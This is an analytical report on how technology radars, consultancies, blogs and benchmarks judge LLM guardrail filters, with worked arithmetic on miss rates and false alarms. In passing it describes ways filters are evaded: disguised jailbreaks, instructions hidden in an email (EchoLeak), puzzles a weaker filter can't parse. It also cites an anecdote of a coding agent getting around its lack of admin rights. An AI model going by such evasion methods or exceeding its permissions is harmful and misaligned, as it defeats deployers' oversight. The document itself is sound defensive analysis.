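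All three entries fail the citation test, but Thoughtworks has a partial defence, since no single figure would have been right for every configuration of NeMo Guardrails. The toolkit also includes Colang, a language for scripting conversations, which a bank could use to make its chatbot check a customer's identity before discussing an account. That feature is useful however many jailbreaks the toolkit's detector misses. However, Thoughtworks also wrote that the toolkit "ensures outputs remain safe, on-topic and compliant", which is a strong enough claim to need a figure.

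Growing use is also a slightly circular reason to promote a tool. Thoughtworks' engineers presumably read the Radar, so listing a tool in Assess may lead more teams to use it, and that use then counts towards its promotion. The entries don't give the number of teams that used the toolkit or mention any that stopped using it.

Thoughtworks gave much broader advice in *LLM Guardrails* (October 2024), published between the first two NeMo entries. It recommended guardrails for "every LLM application" and said teams should keep improving their rules. It named NeMo Guardrails, Guardrails AI and Aporia Guardrails as frameworks that teams had found useful, again without accuracy figures. Yet it placed the technique in its Trial ring, which it now describes as suited to projects that can handle the risk.

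The entry's definition of a guardrail includes guidelines and policies as well as filters, so a deployer could comply with a written policy and a limit on prompt length, which would do little harm. Putting a filter on every application is a bigger step. Suppose a company's internal tool for summarising meeting notes receives one attack in every 10,000 prompts. A filter with 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate would raise about 222 false alarms for each attack it caught, and the company might reasonably decide not to use it.

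### Passkeys and planted bugs

Thoughtworks does quote measurements for some technologies. Its *Techniques* (2026), in the April volume, puts passkeys in Adopt. A passkey replaces a password with a cryptographic key that stays on the user's device. According to the entry, more than 15 billion accounts could use passkeys, Google reports a 30% improvement in sign-in success across 800 million users, and Amazon found sign-ins six times faster than with traditional methods.

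The Radar does include numbers, but these measure convenience and reach. The case for passkeys' security rests on their design. Each passkey works only with the website it belongs to, so a lookalike site set up to steal it receives nothing, whereas such a site can intercept a code sent by text message. Readers can follow this argument, and see where it stops applying, without test results. For example, Thoughtworks warns that an account that falls back on text messages becomes vulnerable to phishing again.

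A filter has no comparable argument in its favour, because whether it flags a particular attack depends on patterns it learned in training, and only testing can show how often it succeeds. Thoughtworks therefore needed a security measurement more for NeMo Guardrails than for passkeys, but it didn't have one for either. This may reflect which figures were available as much as the board's standards. Google and Amazon publish results from huge numbers of users, and Thoughtworks could quote them at no cost.

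The April volume also recommends mutation testing, which it places in the Trial ring, for measuring how well a program's automated tests detect faults. Engineers plant deliberate bugs in the program and check whether the tests fail. Thoughtworks calls this "the most honest signal" of fault detection and warns that high coverage percentages can conceal tests that check very little. The share of planted bugs that the tests catch is their recall. Engineers would measure a guardrail's recall by sending it known attacks and counting how many it blocks. Five months earlier, Thoughtworks had promoted a guardrail toolkit partly for its coverage.

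### From filters to permissions

None of the 118 entries in the April 2026 volume is a guardrail toolkit. Thoughtworks dropped NeMo Guardrails one volume after it reached the top ring, but this was not a demotion. Thoughtworks removes entries to make room for new ones, and says that removal is no reflection on their value and that an entry from one of the last few volumes is probably still relevant. The removal therefore can't show whether new measurements would change the rating.

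Thoughtworks did change what it wrote about safety. In "Securing permission-hungry agents", one of the volume's themes, it observes that the most useful agents need access to private data and real systems, and argues that safeguards have not kept up. Models still can't reliably tell trusted instructions from untrusted input. Thoughtworks borrows the term "lethal trifecta" from the software developer Simon Willison, who uses it for an agent that combines private data, untrusted content and the ability to act on the outside world. It argues that most useful agents now fit this description by default. It lists several defences that it says every team should have, but adds that "there is no silver bullet". It expects safe systems to consist of several tightly constrained agents, with strong monitoring, instead of one powerful agent.

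Two of the recommended defences limit what an agent can do after an attack has succeeded. Zero trust architecture, in Adopt, means checking identity and permission at every step and granting as little access as possible. Sandboxed execution, in Trial, means running a coding agent in an isolated environment with limited access to files and the network. Thoughtworks quotes no test results for either and again argues from their design. For example, an agent in a sandbox with no internet connection cannot send out the customer list, even if every filter misses an injected instruction to do so.

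In practice, the isolation is rarely so complete. Thoughtworks notes that a productive sandbox needs secure access to model providers and to services such as GitHub, where programmers store code. An attacker may be able to send stolen data out through one of those connections. A sandbox still leaves far fewer routes to defend, and an engineer can list them, whereas nobody can list every possible wording of an attack.

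Thoughtworks attributes the shift towards permissions to the growing access and autonomy of agents, although evidence that filters miss attacks would also support it. It also admits that tools are hard to judge. Several of the tools proposed for the April volume were less than a month old, and many had a single maintainer working with a coding agent. The board risks giving outdated guidance if it waits for tools to mature and promoting a fad if it hurries. This is a fair excuse for rating a new tool without a benchmark, but not for rating NeMo Guardrails without one, since it had been on the Radar for 19 months when it reached Adopt.

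The November 2026 volume continues in the same direction. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Thoughtworks urges tighter controls as AI agents spread* that its 11 Adopt entries include agent sandboxing and threat modelling, which means working out in advance who might attack a system and how. Agent sandboxing has moved from Trial to Adopt in seven months. None of the volume's four themes mentions a guardrail product. Guardrails appear only as part of the "harness", Thoughtworks' word for everything engineers build around an agent, including its memory and feedback loops. In *Fragments*, a post introducing the volume, Thoughtworks' chief scientist Fowler (2026) lists security as one of five concerns for large companies and quotes a colleague who asks what an agent may "reach, read and change".

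Thoughtworks has also become warier of human approval as a safeguard. Its *Human-in-the-loop theater* describes an approval step in which a person clicks yes without really checking. The November volume links this danger to developers who run several agents at once and can't keep up with the reviewing. Guardrails create a similar problem if attacks are rare and every alarm goes to a person, who soon learns that approving is nearly always right.

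### A smaller radar that quotes a failure rate

Rubinlake, a consultancy with its own technology radar, puts the toolkit in Trial in its entry *NeMo Guardrails*. Like Thoughtworks, it cites adoption, but it gives more detail: named corporate users, about 446,000 downloads in the 30 days to 30 September 2026, and a steady series of releases. The entry ends with an offer to help readers bring the technologies they have assessed into production, so Rubinlake has a commercial reason to make those technologies sound usable.

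The entry also quotes a published failure rate from Hackett and colleagues, who got most of their disguised attack prompts past NVIDIA's jailbreak detector. It gives the figures, the researchers and the type of attack, so it passes the citation test. The result applies to one optional filter in the toolkit. The attackers were also deliberately trying to evade that filter, so it may do better against people who paste in a well-known jailbreak.

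This detector appears to be one of the three NVIDIA services that Thoughtworks listed in support of the move to Trial. Hackett and colleagues released their paper in April 2025, the month of that move and seven months before the move to Adopt. The board may have known of the result and decided that teams could use a different filter, but the Adopt entry does not mention the result.

Rubinlake's Trial rating is compatible with the failure rate because the rating comes with conditions. The firm considers the toolkit a weaker fit for agents with powerful tools, where limited permissions and sandboxing "matter more than filtering text". It tells readers to attack their own configuration with disguised prompts like those in the research before going live, and to treat guardrails as one layer of defence. It also reports that older versions could let content through when a check crashed, a fault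 that a benchmark of a filter's accuracy would not reveal. A release in summer 2026 fixed this for streamed replies.

This entry gives more information about how well the toolkit protects than all three of Thoughtworks' entries combined. But it is hard to tell whether the failure rate influenced the rating, because Rubinlake also complains that new releases keep breaking existing code, which could be enough to keep a tool out of Adopt. The entry gives no false positive rate, and its suggested success criteria for a trial are the added delay and the cost per request. A team could meet both criteria with a filter that catches very little if it treated the recommended attack tests as a formality.

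### Advice from McKinsey and BCG

The large strategy consultancies write mainly for executives, and their guides cover how to organise a company's defences. McKinsey's *Deploying agentic AI with safety and security* lists questions for technology leaders to ask before and during a deployment. McKinsey treats an agent as a "digital insider" that, like an employee, can do harm by mistake or after an attacker has compromised it. It recommends access rules for agents as well as people, records of each agent's prompts and decisions, a way to shut an agent down, and self-contained environments. Input and output guardrails supplement the access rules and are meant to prevent adversarial prompts from triggering unsafe behaviour.

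The guide gives many figures, but none about filters. McKinsey estimates the potential value of agents at $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year and reports that 80% of organisations have encountered risky behaviour from them, such as improper exposure of data. The second figure is a reason to want protection, but not evidence that guardrails provide it. McKinsey also writes that a contingency plan and a sandbox, together with access management and guardrails, can "effectively isolate" an agent that seeks privileges it shouldn't have. It cites no test, but the claim is plausible because the sandbox and access rules could contain the agent even if the filter failed.

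Boston Consulting Group (BCG) warns in *The Four Pillars CIOs Can Use to Scale Agentic AI* that probabilistic outputs "break the foundations of traditional controls". A conventional control, such as a spending limit, gives the same result every time, while a language model may give different answers to the same question. Guard models are also language models, so a company that accepts BCG's warning should be as wary of a guard model's verdicts as of the agent's answers, and should want to know how often those verdicts are wrong.

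Neither firm names a best guardrail product, so it would be unfair to fault them for not ranking products by accuracy. Their order of priorities is also sensible, with much of the protection coming from access rules and isolation. But McKinsey's guide could leave an executive believing that guardrails prevent manipulation, when even a good filter only makes it less frequent. Consultancies can measure how much less frequent by benchmarking guardrails, as the AI consultancy ML6 has done.

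### What use in production can reveal

Thoughtworks presents the Radar as a record of experience. In DX's interview *The Thoughtworks Technology Radar*, Rebecca Parsons describes it as the firm's take on the technologies it "has exposure to". Fowler is a little more cautious in *Fragments* (2026), his post on the April volume, where he describes the entries as things that Thoughtworks has used or that have "otherwise caught our eye".

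There are good reasons to trust such experience. A client project runs a filter for months on real traffic, with a budget and with users who complain, rather than on a benchmark's fixed list of prompts. The team finds out whether the checks slow replies too much, what the extra model calls cost, whether upgrades break the application and whether false alarms drive customers away. Engineers tend to switch off a guardrail that causes too much trouble, so continued use is evidence that a tool is at least tolerable, which matters because a filter protects users only while it is running. Thoughtworks also has less reason than NVIDIA to overstate the merits of NVIDIA's toolkit.

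Some of a filter's misses come to light in production, such as when a customer posts a screenshot of a chatbot insulting them. But if a planted instruction gets an agent to copy private data to an outsider, the record may look like any other tool call, and the victim may never find out.

How badly this can distort a team's judgement depends on the numbers. Suppose a project handles 100,000 prompts, 10 of them attacks, and the model resists 80% of the attacks that get past the filter. One team uses filter A, with 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate. Another team with similar traffic uses filter B, with 50% recall and a 0.5% false positive rate.

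| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 2,000 | 500 |
| Attacks that the filter misses, on average | 1 | 5 |
| Attacks that succeed, on average | 0.2 | 1 |
| Chance that no attack succeeds | 82% | 35% |
| Chance that no attack succeeds in five such projects | 36% | 0.5% |

Over those few months, the first team has to deal with four times as many false alarms as the second and will probably see no successful attack. The second team also has a more than one-in-three chance of seeing none. If the teams compare their experiences, they may well rate B higher, although it lets through five times as many attacks. B could still be the right choice where a successful attack does little damage, but the teams would be choosing it without knowing how much protection they were giving up.

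Experience pooled across projects is much better evidence. Over five projects, B is almost certain to let at least one attack succeed, while A has a fair chance of stopping them all. A consultancy with many clients could notice that difference, which gives Thoughtworks' judgement more weight than a single engineer's. But this calculation assumes that teams notice every successful attack. If they notice only one in five, five projects are no more informative than one project where they notice them all. Thoughtworks' entries on NeMo Guardrails give no count of projects, prompts or incidents, so a reader can't tell how much experience with attacks supports the move to Adopt.

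A team can estimate the missing recall figure without waiting for real attacks by sending its own guardrail a few hundred known ones, just as mutation testing plants known bugs. With 300 attacks, the margin of error on a recall of 90% is between three and four percentage points. That is easily precise enough to tell A from B, provided the test attacks resemble those the application will face.

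## What engineering blogs, comparison lists and community guides cite

Blogs, statistics pages and community guides offer free advice on guardrails to engineers who don't pay for analysts' reports. Some of them give error rates, which Thoughtworks' entries and KuppingerCole's ranking do not, but readers may not find any tests behind those rates.

### Nine articles and guides

This section compares nine articles and guides from 2025 and 2026 by engineers, a consultancy, security vendors and writers of statistics pages. They came from searches for advice on guardrails and for one often-repeated statistic about prompt injection. They show a range of practice but not how common each kind of article is, and searching for a repeated statistic makes the sample more likely to include careless repetition.

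*AI Agent Security in 2026*, a post on an engineer's personal site, examines the products more closely than any other source here. It covers seven, from NeMo Guardrails to OpenAI's moderation tools, and lists limits that their makers admit. NVIDIA warns that its built-in guardrails may not suit a given production use. Meta warns that prompt injection could bypass Llama Guard 4, and refers readers to a separate model that detects such attacks. The post concludes that filters are cheap and worth buying, but that a deployer shouldn't treat one as a security perimeter.

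The price is low. Amazon charges $0.15 for 1,000 text units of up to 1,000 characters each, so content filtering for a million short prompts costs $150. But that figure doesn't account for false alarms, and the comparison has no false positive rate for any of the seven products.

Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) is more critical of filters. A filter has to be fast, so it usually runs on a less capable model than the one it protects. An attacker can therefore hide an instruction in a puzzle that only the more capable model can solve. A filter as capable as the main model would make every prompt slower and more expensive. Red Hat compares guardrails to web application firewalls, which block some attacks on an insecure website without making it secure.

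This argument shows that a determined attacker can get past a filter, but not how often attackers do. Red Hat gives no miss rate for any guardrail, though it does give figures for some alternatives. One of these, training a model to rank its instructions by authority, succeeds in about 95% of cases on the best test and 72% on some others, and Red Hat considers one failure in 20 too many. A filter with 90% recall would fail that standard too. Red Hat has little commercial reason to criticize guardrails, since its own platform supports NeMo Guardrails and another of its posts describes input and output guardrails as common controls.

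Agentic Software Engineering's *Guardrails*, an online guide, lists tools from NVIDIA, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and others without accuracy figures, and advises readers not to rely on them. It supports this advice with a study and an anecdote from social media. In the study, Daphne Ippolito and colleagues got the coding assistant GitHub Copilot to reproduce copyrighted code, despite its filter, by changing variable names to French. That filter looks for matches with public code, so the result may not carry over to guard models, which classify what a text means. In the anecdote, a user's coding agent found a way around not having administrator rights on his computer. If anything, that is evidence against restricted permissions, which critics of filters usually recommend instead.

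*Prompt Injection Statistics 2026* (Elad, 2026), an article on the statistics site SQ Magazine, gives the error rates that the engineers leave out. Elad reports false positive rates of 10% to 25% for AI security tools and says that baseline systems miss 20% to 40% of attacks. He names no product, test set or tester for these figures. The article lists six references at the end but doesn't show which figure came from which.

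Taken at face value, the figures make filters look nearly useless where attacks are rare. If one prompt in a thousand is an attack, a filter at the better end of both ranges raises about 125 false alarms for each attack it catches. In contrast, *Prompt injection explained*, by the threat detection vendor Vectra AI, cites research in which both error rates were below 1% on the AgentDojo benchmark. The tested method, PromptArmor, uses an off-the-shelf language model as the detector. With the same share of attacks, it would raise at most about 10 false alarms for each attack it catches. Both articles could be right about some filter on some data, but only Vectra AI names a method and a benchmark that a reader can look up.

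Obsidian Security's *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Agents* advises security teams to keep the false positive rate below 2% "to avoid alert fatigue", but gives no source for the threshold. If the rate means the share of harmless prompts flagged, a rate just under 2% would still give the online shop about 22 false alarms for each attack caught.

Cankurt's *AI Security Statistics 2026* cites SQ Magazine for the claim that current methods detect only 23% of sophisticated prompt injection attempts. In a separate study of 33 servers that supply tools to AI agents, Cankurt reviewed scanners' findings by hand and found that about 78% were false positives. A similar review of a guardrail's alarms would be more useful to buyers than the 23% figure.

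A vendor's statistics page can also be careful. Aona's *AI Security Statistics 2026* reports only ten findings, all from IBM and OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on application security. IBM found that one in five of the 600 organisations in its study had a breach involving shadow AI, meaning AI tools that employees use without approval. Aona points out that all 600 had already suffered a breach of some kind. Cankurt reports the figure as one in five organisations without that qualification, which makes such breaches seem more common than IBM's data can show. None of Aona's ten findings is about filters, however, so the page doesn't help anyone choose one.

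Koul, Moss and colleagues (2026) draw on their own experience in *The VibeSec Reckoning*. They work in Thoughtworks' marketing department, where they took over a prototype that a colleague had built with AI coding tools. The AI recommended making a storage area public, and a service account received far more access than its task required. People caught both mistakes. The team now gives its coding agents written security rules, backed by automated checks that block unsafe code.

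| Source | Author's interest | Author's own test | Data and settings public? | Accuracy figures for filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Agent Security in 2026* | Engineer's personal site | None, compares documentation | – | None in its comparison |
| Red Hat | Sells a platform that runs guardrails | None | – | None |
| Agentic Software Engineering | Free guide | None | – | None |
| Elad | Statistics site | None | – | Many, with no identifiable test |
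| Cankurt | Formerly in security sales, now independent | Of AI-written code and tool servers, not filters | Methods summarised | One, credited to SQ Magazine |
| Vectra AI | Sells threat detection | None | – | One pair, from named research |
| Obsidian Security | Sells security for business software and agents | None | – | A target, with no source |
| Aona | Sells monitoring of employees' AI use | None | – | None |
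| Koul and colleagues | Consultancy's marketing team | None, reports two near misses | – | None |

None of the nine bases its advice about filters on a test its author ran. This is a less serious fault in the warnings against relying on filters, because one known bypass is enough to show that a filter can fail, though any claim about how often it fails needs a test.

### Where the 73% came from

Koul and colleagues support their case with a table of ten statistics. One is that 73% of AI systems had "prompt injection exposure in 2026 audits", which they credit to a page on SQ Magazine called "AI Coding Security Statistics". Elad's article on the same site, published two months earlier, gives the same figure at the top without a source. Further down, Elad attributes it to Cisco's *State of AI Security 2026*, as the share of audited systems in live use that had this weakness.

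Cisco says that report covers attacks on AI systems, weaknesses in the AI supply chain, the risks of agents, and government policy. It also contains survey results. Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments* quotes one, that 29% of organisations felt prepared to secure the agents they planned to deploy. Vectra AI quotes the same result and credits Cisco, but it credits the 73% in the paragraph before to OWASP. Vectra AI therefore knew at least the main findings of Cisco's report and still named a different source for the audits.

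Vectra AI's article seems to date from February 2026, a month before Elad's. If so, Koul and colleagues are probably wrong that the figure describes audits carried out in 2026.

Other companies also attribute the 73% figure to OWASP. Prem AI's *Prompt Injection Attacks in 2025* has almost the same sentence as Vectra AI's article, and both report that only 34.7% of organisations have deployed dedicated defences. ENERGENAI, which sells AI-based threat detection, attributes the 73% to OWASP's 2026 list of risks. Its post dates from March 2026 or earlier, but OWASP (2026) did not publish that list until August. ENERGENAI also writes that teams report deploying defences at a rate of 67%, nearly double the 34.7% in the other two articles.

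OWASP's earlier list is also unlikely to be the source of the claim that auditors found prompt injection in 73% of systems. According to Respan (2026), a vendor that tests AI agents, OWASP ranked the risks in every edition before 2026 purely by a vote of practitioners. Practitioners could vote prompt injection into first place without measuring how often auditors find it.

The trail of citations ends at an Obsidian Security article. As of October 2026, it says that OWASP ranks prompt injection first and that the vulnerability appears "consistently across production AI deployments assessed during security audits". Vectra AI's sentence is nearly the same but has "over 73%" instead of "consistently". Obsidian may have removed a number it couldn't support, or another writer may have added one to Obsidian's sentence. None of these articles identifies the auditors, the number of systems they examined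 or what they counted as exposure.

Cankurt repeats the figure and cites SQ Magazine, on a page whose stated policy is to leave out any statistic without a traceable primary source. Readers who rely on that policy have no reason to check the figure.

Other figures in Koul and colleagues' table, however, have clearer origins. Their figure that 25% of AI-generated code has confirmed vulnerabilities can be traced directly to Cankurt's own test of 522 code samples from six models. They cite SQ Magazine for a 44% rise in attacks on applications, but Cankurt cites IBM's threat researchers for a 44% rise in attacks on public-facing applications, so a better source probably exists.

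The 73% figure matters little to Koul and colleagues' advice, because automated checks on code would be worth having at 30% or at 90%. Relying on it could do more harm in a request for money to buy a filter. Even an accurate figure would only show how many systems are vulnerable, and an auditor could count a system as vulnerable after one successful attack even if its filter had stopped nine others.

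### OWASP's evidence and its advice

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications is a list of risks, with advice on how to reduce each one. The 2026 edition is the first to use incident data as well as practitioners' votes. According to Respan, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public databases and classified the 6,639 that had enough detail. OWASP gave the incidents a quarter of the weight in the ranking and the vote three quarters.

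Practitioners ranked prompt injection first in the vote, but it ranks twelfth in the incident record. *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection. Neither one is lying* (2026) reports only weak agreement between the two rankings. The publisher, RockCyber, is the firm of Rock Lambros, whom Cyber Security News names as one of the two project leads. OWASP credits hundreds of experts with developing the guide, but the vote was a survey of about 29 practitioners. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two rankings match perfectly and 0 when they agree no better than chance, was 0.20. Its 90% confidence interval runs from −0.16 to 0.57, so the data are compatible with both no agreement and moderate agreement.

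Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports OWASP's explanation that teams "fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. If that is right, defences of some kind are working, but a count of incidents can't show whether filters or restricted permissions stopped the attacks. RockCyber's explanation is that public databases record flaws in particular versions of particular products, and a model that follows a planted instruction usually has no such flaw to report. RockCyber adds that such a model gives fluent, confident answers, which monitoring systems classify as normal operation. Many attacks may therefore never be recorded. Another possibility is that prompt injection has so far done less harm than practitioners fear.

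None of this evidence compares filters, and OWASP doesn't use it to recommend one. The ten entries are kinds of risk. OWASP's AI Exchange, a separate guide, has a section of tool ratings, but that section comes after a list of red-teaming tools.

Vendors themselves connect the list to their products. Eleven days after OWASP published it, Meiri (2026) summarised it for the internet company Akamai in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* and included Akamai's Firewall for AI among the key points. Respan explains the list in detail, then describes its own testing service. OWASP's ranking supports only the view that the problem matters, but a reader could easily think it also supports these products.

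OWASP recommends that developers assume attackers will eventually get past the model's ability to tell instructions from data, and that they limit what the model can do and what its output can reach. For "excessive agency", which rose from sixth to third place, it advises giving agents fewer tools, with fewer functions and narrower permissions. The incidents and the vote give this risk similar importance, and RockCyber suggests spending first on risks where the two match.

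The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the government's advisory body on computer security, is similarly pessimistic about filters and any other fix. Vectra AI quotes the centre's warning that injection through documents and web pages "may never be fully fixed". The warning is a judgement about how language models work, not a measurement of any product, and it gives deployers a reason to plan for attacks that get through.

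### Why limits on an agent depend less on accuracy

Suppose attackers send the online shop's assistant 1,000 planted instructions in a year, each asking for a $1,000 refund. The shop bought its filter because an advisory put the filter's recall at 90%, but its recall on these attacks is 50%. The model resists 80% of the instructions that get past the filter.

| | If recall were 90% | At the real recall of 50% |
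|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 20 | 100 |
| Loss with no limit on refunds | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| Loss with refunds capped at $200 | $4,000 | $20,000 |

The bad advice about the filter makes the loss five times what the shop expected, with or without the cap. But the cap reduces the loss by 80% in both columns. A consultant could recommend the cap without knowing the filter's recall, and the shop could check that it works by requesting a $201 refund. The shop would also need a limit per customer, because attackers who learn of the cap may request more refunds at $200 each.

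Some limits remove a kind of attack altogether. Red Hat describes a design called type-directed privilege separation, in which an agent that can't take actions reads the untrusted text and passes only structured data of approved types to a second agent, which can act but never sees the original text. In the shop, the first agent might pass on an order number, an amount and a reason chosen from a fixed list. An instruction to email the customer database to a stranger fits none of these fields, so it never reaches the second agent. The attacker can still supply a false amount, so the shop still needs the cap.

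Design advice needs its own evidence, because limits have drawbacks and people make mistakes in setting them. Red Hat reports that this separation greatly reduced successful attacks in benchmarks, but that agents sometimes did their jobs worse because the structured data left out context. Developers also have to build the separation into each application, which is much more work than connecting a filter. Red Hat also discusses a rule against agents that combine three risks much like those in Willison's lethal trifecta. The rule protects only if someone has labelled every tool and data source correctly, and a trustworthy source can later become unsafe.

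*AI Agent Security in 2026* goes further and argues that none of the seven filters would have stopped six serious incidents from 2025 and 2026. This is plainly true of some of them. The Azure MCP Server, which connects agents to Microsoft's cloud services, lacked an authentication check, so an attacker could reach it directly without sending any text through a model. In another case, someone published malicious versions of axios, a popular software package, and any coding agent that installed one also installed a backdoor.

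Unlike the other incidents, EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, is direct evidence that a filter missed an attack. It began with an email containing hidden instructions, which Microsoft's own injection filter examined and let through. But this shows only that one filter missed one carefully written message. The author did not run the seven products on it, and six incidents picked to illustrate an argument can't show what share of all attacks a filter would stop.

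The case for limits is also weaker where the harm comes from what the model says. A homework helper for teenagers may have no tools and no access to private data, so the deployer has no permissions to remove. If it encourages a child to self-harm, the harm occurs when the child reads the reply. The deployer can choose a better-behaved model or restrict the subjects it will discuss, but will probably still want an output filter, and can't choose a good one without knowing how often each candidate misses such replies.

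## What research benchmarks measure

Deployers can look up miss rates for many well-known guard models and a few cloud services. Since 2024, academic and government researchers have compared these filters on thousands of texts they had already labelled harmful or harmless. The same filter can catch nearly every harmful text in one comparison and almost none in another, often because of how the researchers built the test.

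### Building a test for filters

Researchers first collect texts by taking real chatbot conversations, reusing older test sets or having a language model write new prompts. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) mostly took the last approach for *ExpGuard*, which includes 2,275 test items about finance, medicine and law. They gathered technical terms from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write harmful prompts about them. One is a request for methods to "obscure high haircuts in asset evaluations". In finance, a haircut is a cut in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so the user wants to make an asset look safer than it is. A filter that misses this meaning will probably let the prompt through.

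The test also needs harmless texts, because a filter that flagged everything would get a perfect score without them. For ExpGuard, Choi and colleagues turned Wikipedia articles into ordinary questions on the same subjects. In *Poly-Guard*, which has more than 100,000 items, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to make the harmless texts harder to tell apart from harmful ones. They extracted over 1,000 rules from more than 150 policies, including social media companies' rules and the EU AI Act, and had language models with little or no safety training write prompts that break them. They had a model rewrite these prompts to keep the subject but obey the rule. A filter that reacts to alarming words will wrongly flag many of the rewritten prompts, so false positive rates from Poly-Guard and ExpGuard aren't comparable.

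Next, the researchers label each text according to a policy. Choi and colleagues asked three language models from different companies to choose a category of harm, or none, and kept an item only if at least two chose the same one. Co-authors who work in banking checked the finance labels and agreed with nearly all of them (Cohen's kappa was 0.89 for prompts). No doctors or lawyers checked the medical and legal labels.

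Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) relied more heavily on software to label texts in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*. About 85% of their 79,331 texts come from a collection scored for toxicity by Perspective, an automatic service from Google. They label one of these texts unsafe if the highest of its seven scores is above 0.5, so a guard model is marked wrong when its result differs from Perspective's. But Perspective makes many mistakes itself, and its average F1 score was only 0.32 on the public test sets of prompts that Choi and colleagues used.

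Researchers test each filter by running it on harmful and harmless texts and counting its errors. Most guard models estimate the probability that a text is harmful and flag the text if that probability exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful texts but raises more false alarms. In Choi and colleagues' test, Google's ShieldGemma 9B caught 10% of the harmful prompts at its default threshold and flagged 0.1% of the harmless ones. With the threshold low enough to flag 5% of the harmless prompts, it caught 55% of the harmful ones.

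A guard model can be good at telling harmful texts from harmless ones and still score below other models at a fixed threshold. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3Guard did best on average at ranking harmful texts above harmless ones, a measure that doesn't depend on any one threshold. But at its fixed threshold, its F1 score was 0.828, behind NemoGuard (0.832), WildGuard (0.848) and the paper's own LLaDA-Guard (0.849). The best model for a deployer may therefore depend on whether they can adjust the threshold.

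F1 scores can also make a useless filter look good. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, a filter that flagged everything would score 0.67, and one that flagged half the texts at random would score about 0.50. Kang and colleagues report that the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 has a higher average F1 on Poly-Guard (0.49) than the 8-billion-parameter version (0.42). They take this as evidence that larger guard models aren't always better. But the smaller model seems to have been flagging texts at random, because its recall and F1 imply a precision of about 50% in every domain, on a test set where half the texts are harmful.

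### Misses and false alarms on the same texts

Hu (2026) reports the two kinds of error separately in *Safety-Flag*, a comparison published in September. Hu took about 200 items, half of them harmful, from each of seven older benchmarks and ran every model on the same items. The guard models' results cover only six of the benchmarks, because the seventh is about everyday moral judgements, which guard models aren't meant to make.

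| Filter | Harmful items missed | Harmless items wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B (Google) | 50% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | 35% | 5% |
| Aegis 7B (NVIDIA) | 17% | 19% |
| WildGuard 7B (Allen Institute for AI) | 11% | 13% |
| Average of six general-purpose models | 18% | 33% |

With about 600 harmful items, the margin of error on these miss rates is at most four percentage points, so the gap between WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 is much too large to be due to chance. The false alarm rates of ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 are too close to tell apart. ShieldGemma's miss rate is high partly because Google's policy for it covers only four types of harm, and several of the benchmarks contain many others.

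The bottom row matters because some deployers use an ordinary language model as a filter by giving it a policy and asking for a verdict. The six models Hu tested this way varied widely. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of harmless items, while OLMo 2 7B missed 54% of harmful ones. Their answers could also depend on trivial details of the question. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", the share of immoral actions that Gemma 2 9B missed in one benchmark rose from 6% to 46%. A deployer who writes such a prompt has in effect built a new filter whose error rates nobody has measured.

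General-purpose models can still be good filters. The best in Hu's comparison, Qwen2.5 32B, missed 9% of harmful items across all seven benchmarks and wrongly flagged 19% of harmless ones. *GuardBench* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2024), an earlier comparison of guard models, also found that a general-purpose model of comparable size did about as well without special training.

Harsh and colleagues, who work at the AI company Domyn, ranked 14 open models by recall alone, arguing that a miss does more damage than a false alarm. The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard came first with 84%, but its recall and precision imply that it also flagged 46% of the harmless texts. This model can label a text safe, controversial or unsafe, and Harsh and colleagues counted "controversial" as unsafe. When they counted it as safe instead, recall dropped to 47%, which would put the model tenth, and the implied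 false positive rate dropped to about 7%.

Both ways of counting are valid, but they describe two different filters. Many of the harmless texts in this test fell just short of Perspective's cut-off for toxicity, so the model would probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary customers' questions. Even so, an adviser who recommends the model for its 84% recall should add that a deployer gets this figure only by blocking everything the model labels controversial.

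### Specialised subjects and cloud services

A bank or law firm needs to know how well a filter works on its own subjects. Choi and colleagues report the most useful kind of figure for this, the share of harmful prompts that each guard model catches when its threshold is set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones. Across prompts about finance, medicine and law, ExpGuard, which they trained themselves, caught 86%. WildGuard caught 67%, Llama Guard 3 caught 36% and ShieldGemma caught 21%.

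Llama Guard 2 had an F1 of 0.76 on the same prompts, higher than Llama Guard 3's, but at its default threshold it flagged 25% of the harmless ones. With false positives limited to 1%, it caught only 23% of the harmful prompts, a weakness that F1 alone doesn't show. The legal part of the test has only 540 items, though, so a 1% rate allows at most five false alarms there, and a few odd prompts could change a model's result considerably.

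Poly-Guard is useful to buyers because Kang and colleagues tested commercial services as well as open models. The table shows recall for the Microsoft and Amazon services in five of Poly-Guard's areas, with WildGuard for comparison.

| Area | Azure AI Content Safety | Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media messaging | 13% | 28% | 85% |
| Finance | 0% | 53% | 77% |
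| Law | 0.3% | 33% | 64% |
| Code generation | 0.1% | 37% | 50% |
| Cybersecurity | 2% | 80% | 86% |

Microsoft designed Azure's filter to detect hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and a request for help with insider trading contains none of these. In Choi and colleagues' tests of 12 filters, Azure had the highest F1 (0.81) on a set of prompts that OpenAI had released for testing content moderation, and one of the lowest on finance (0.06). The finance result shows that a bank can't use Azure's filter to stop fraud, but it doesn't show that the filter detects hate speech badly.

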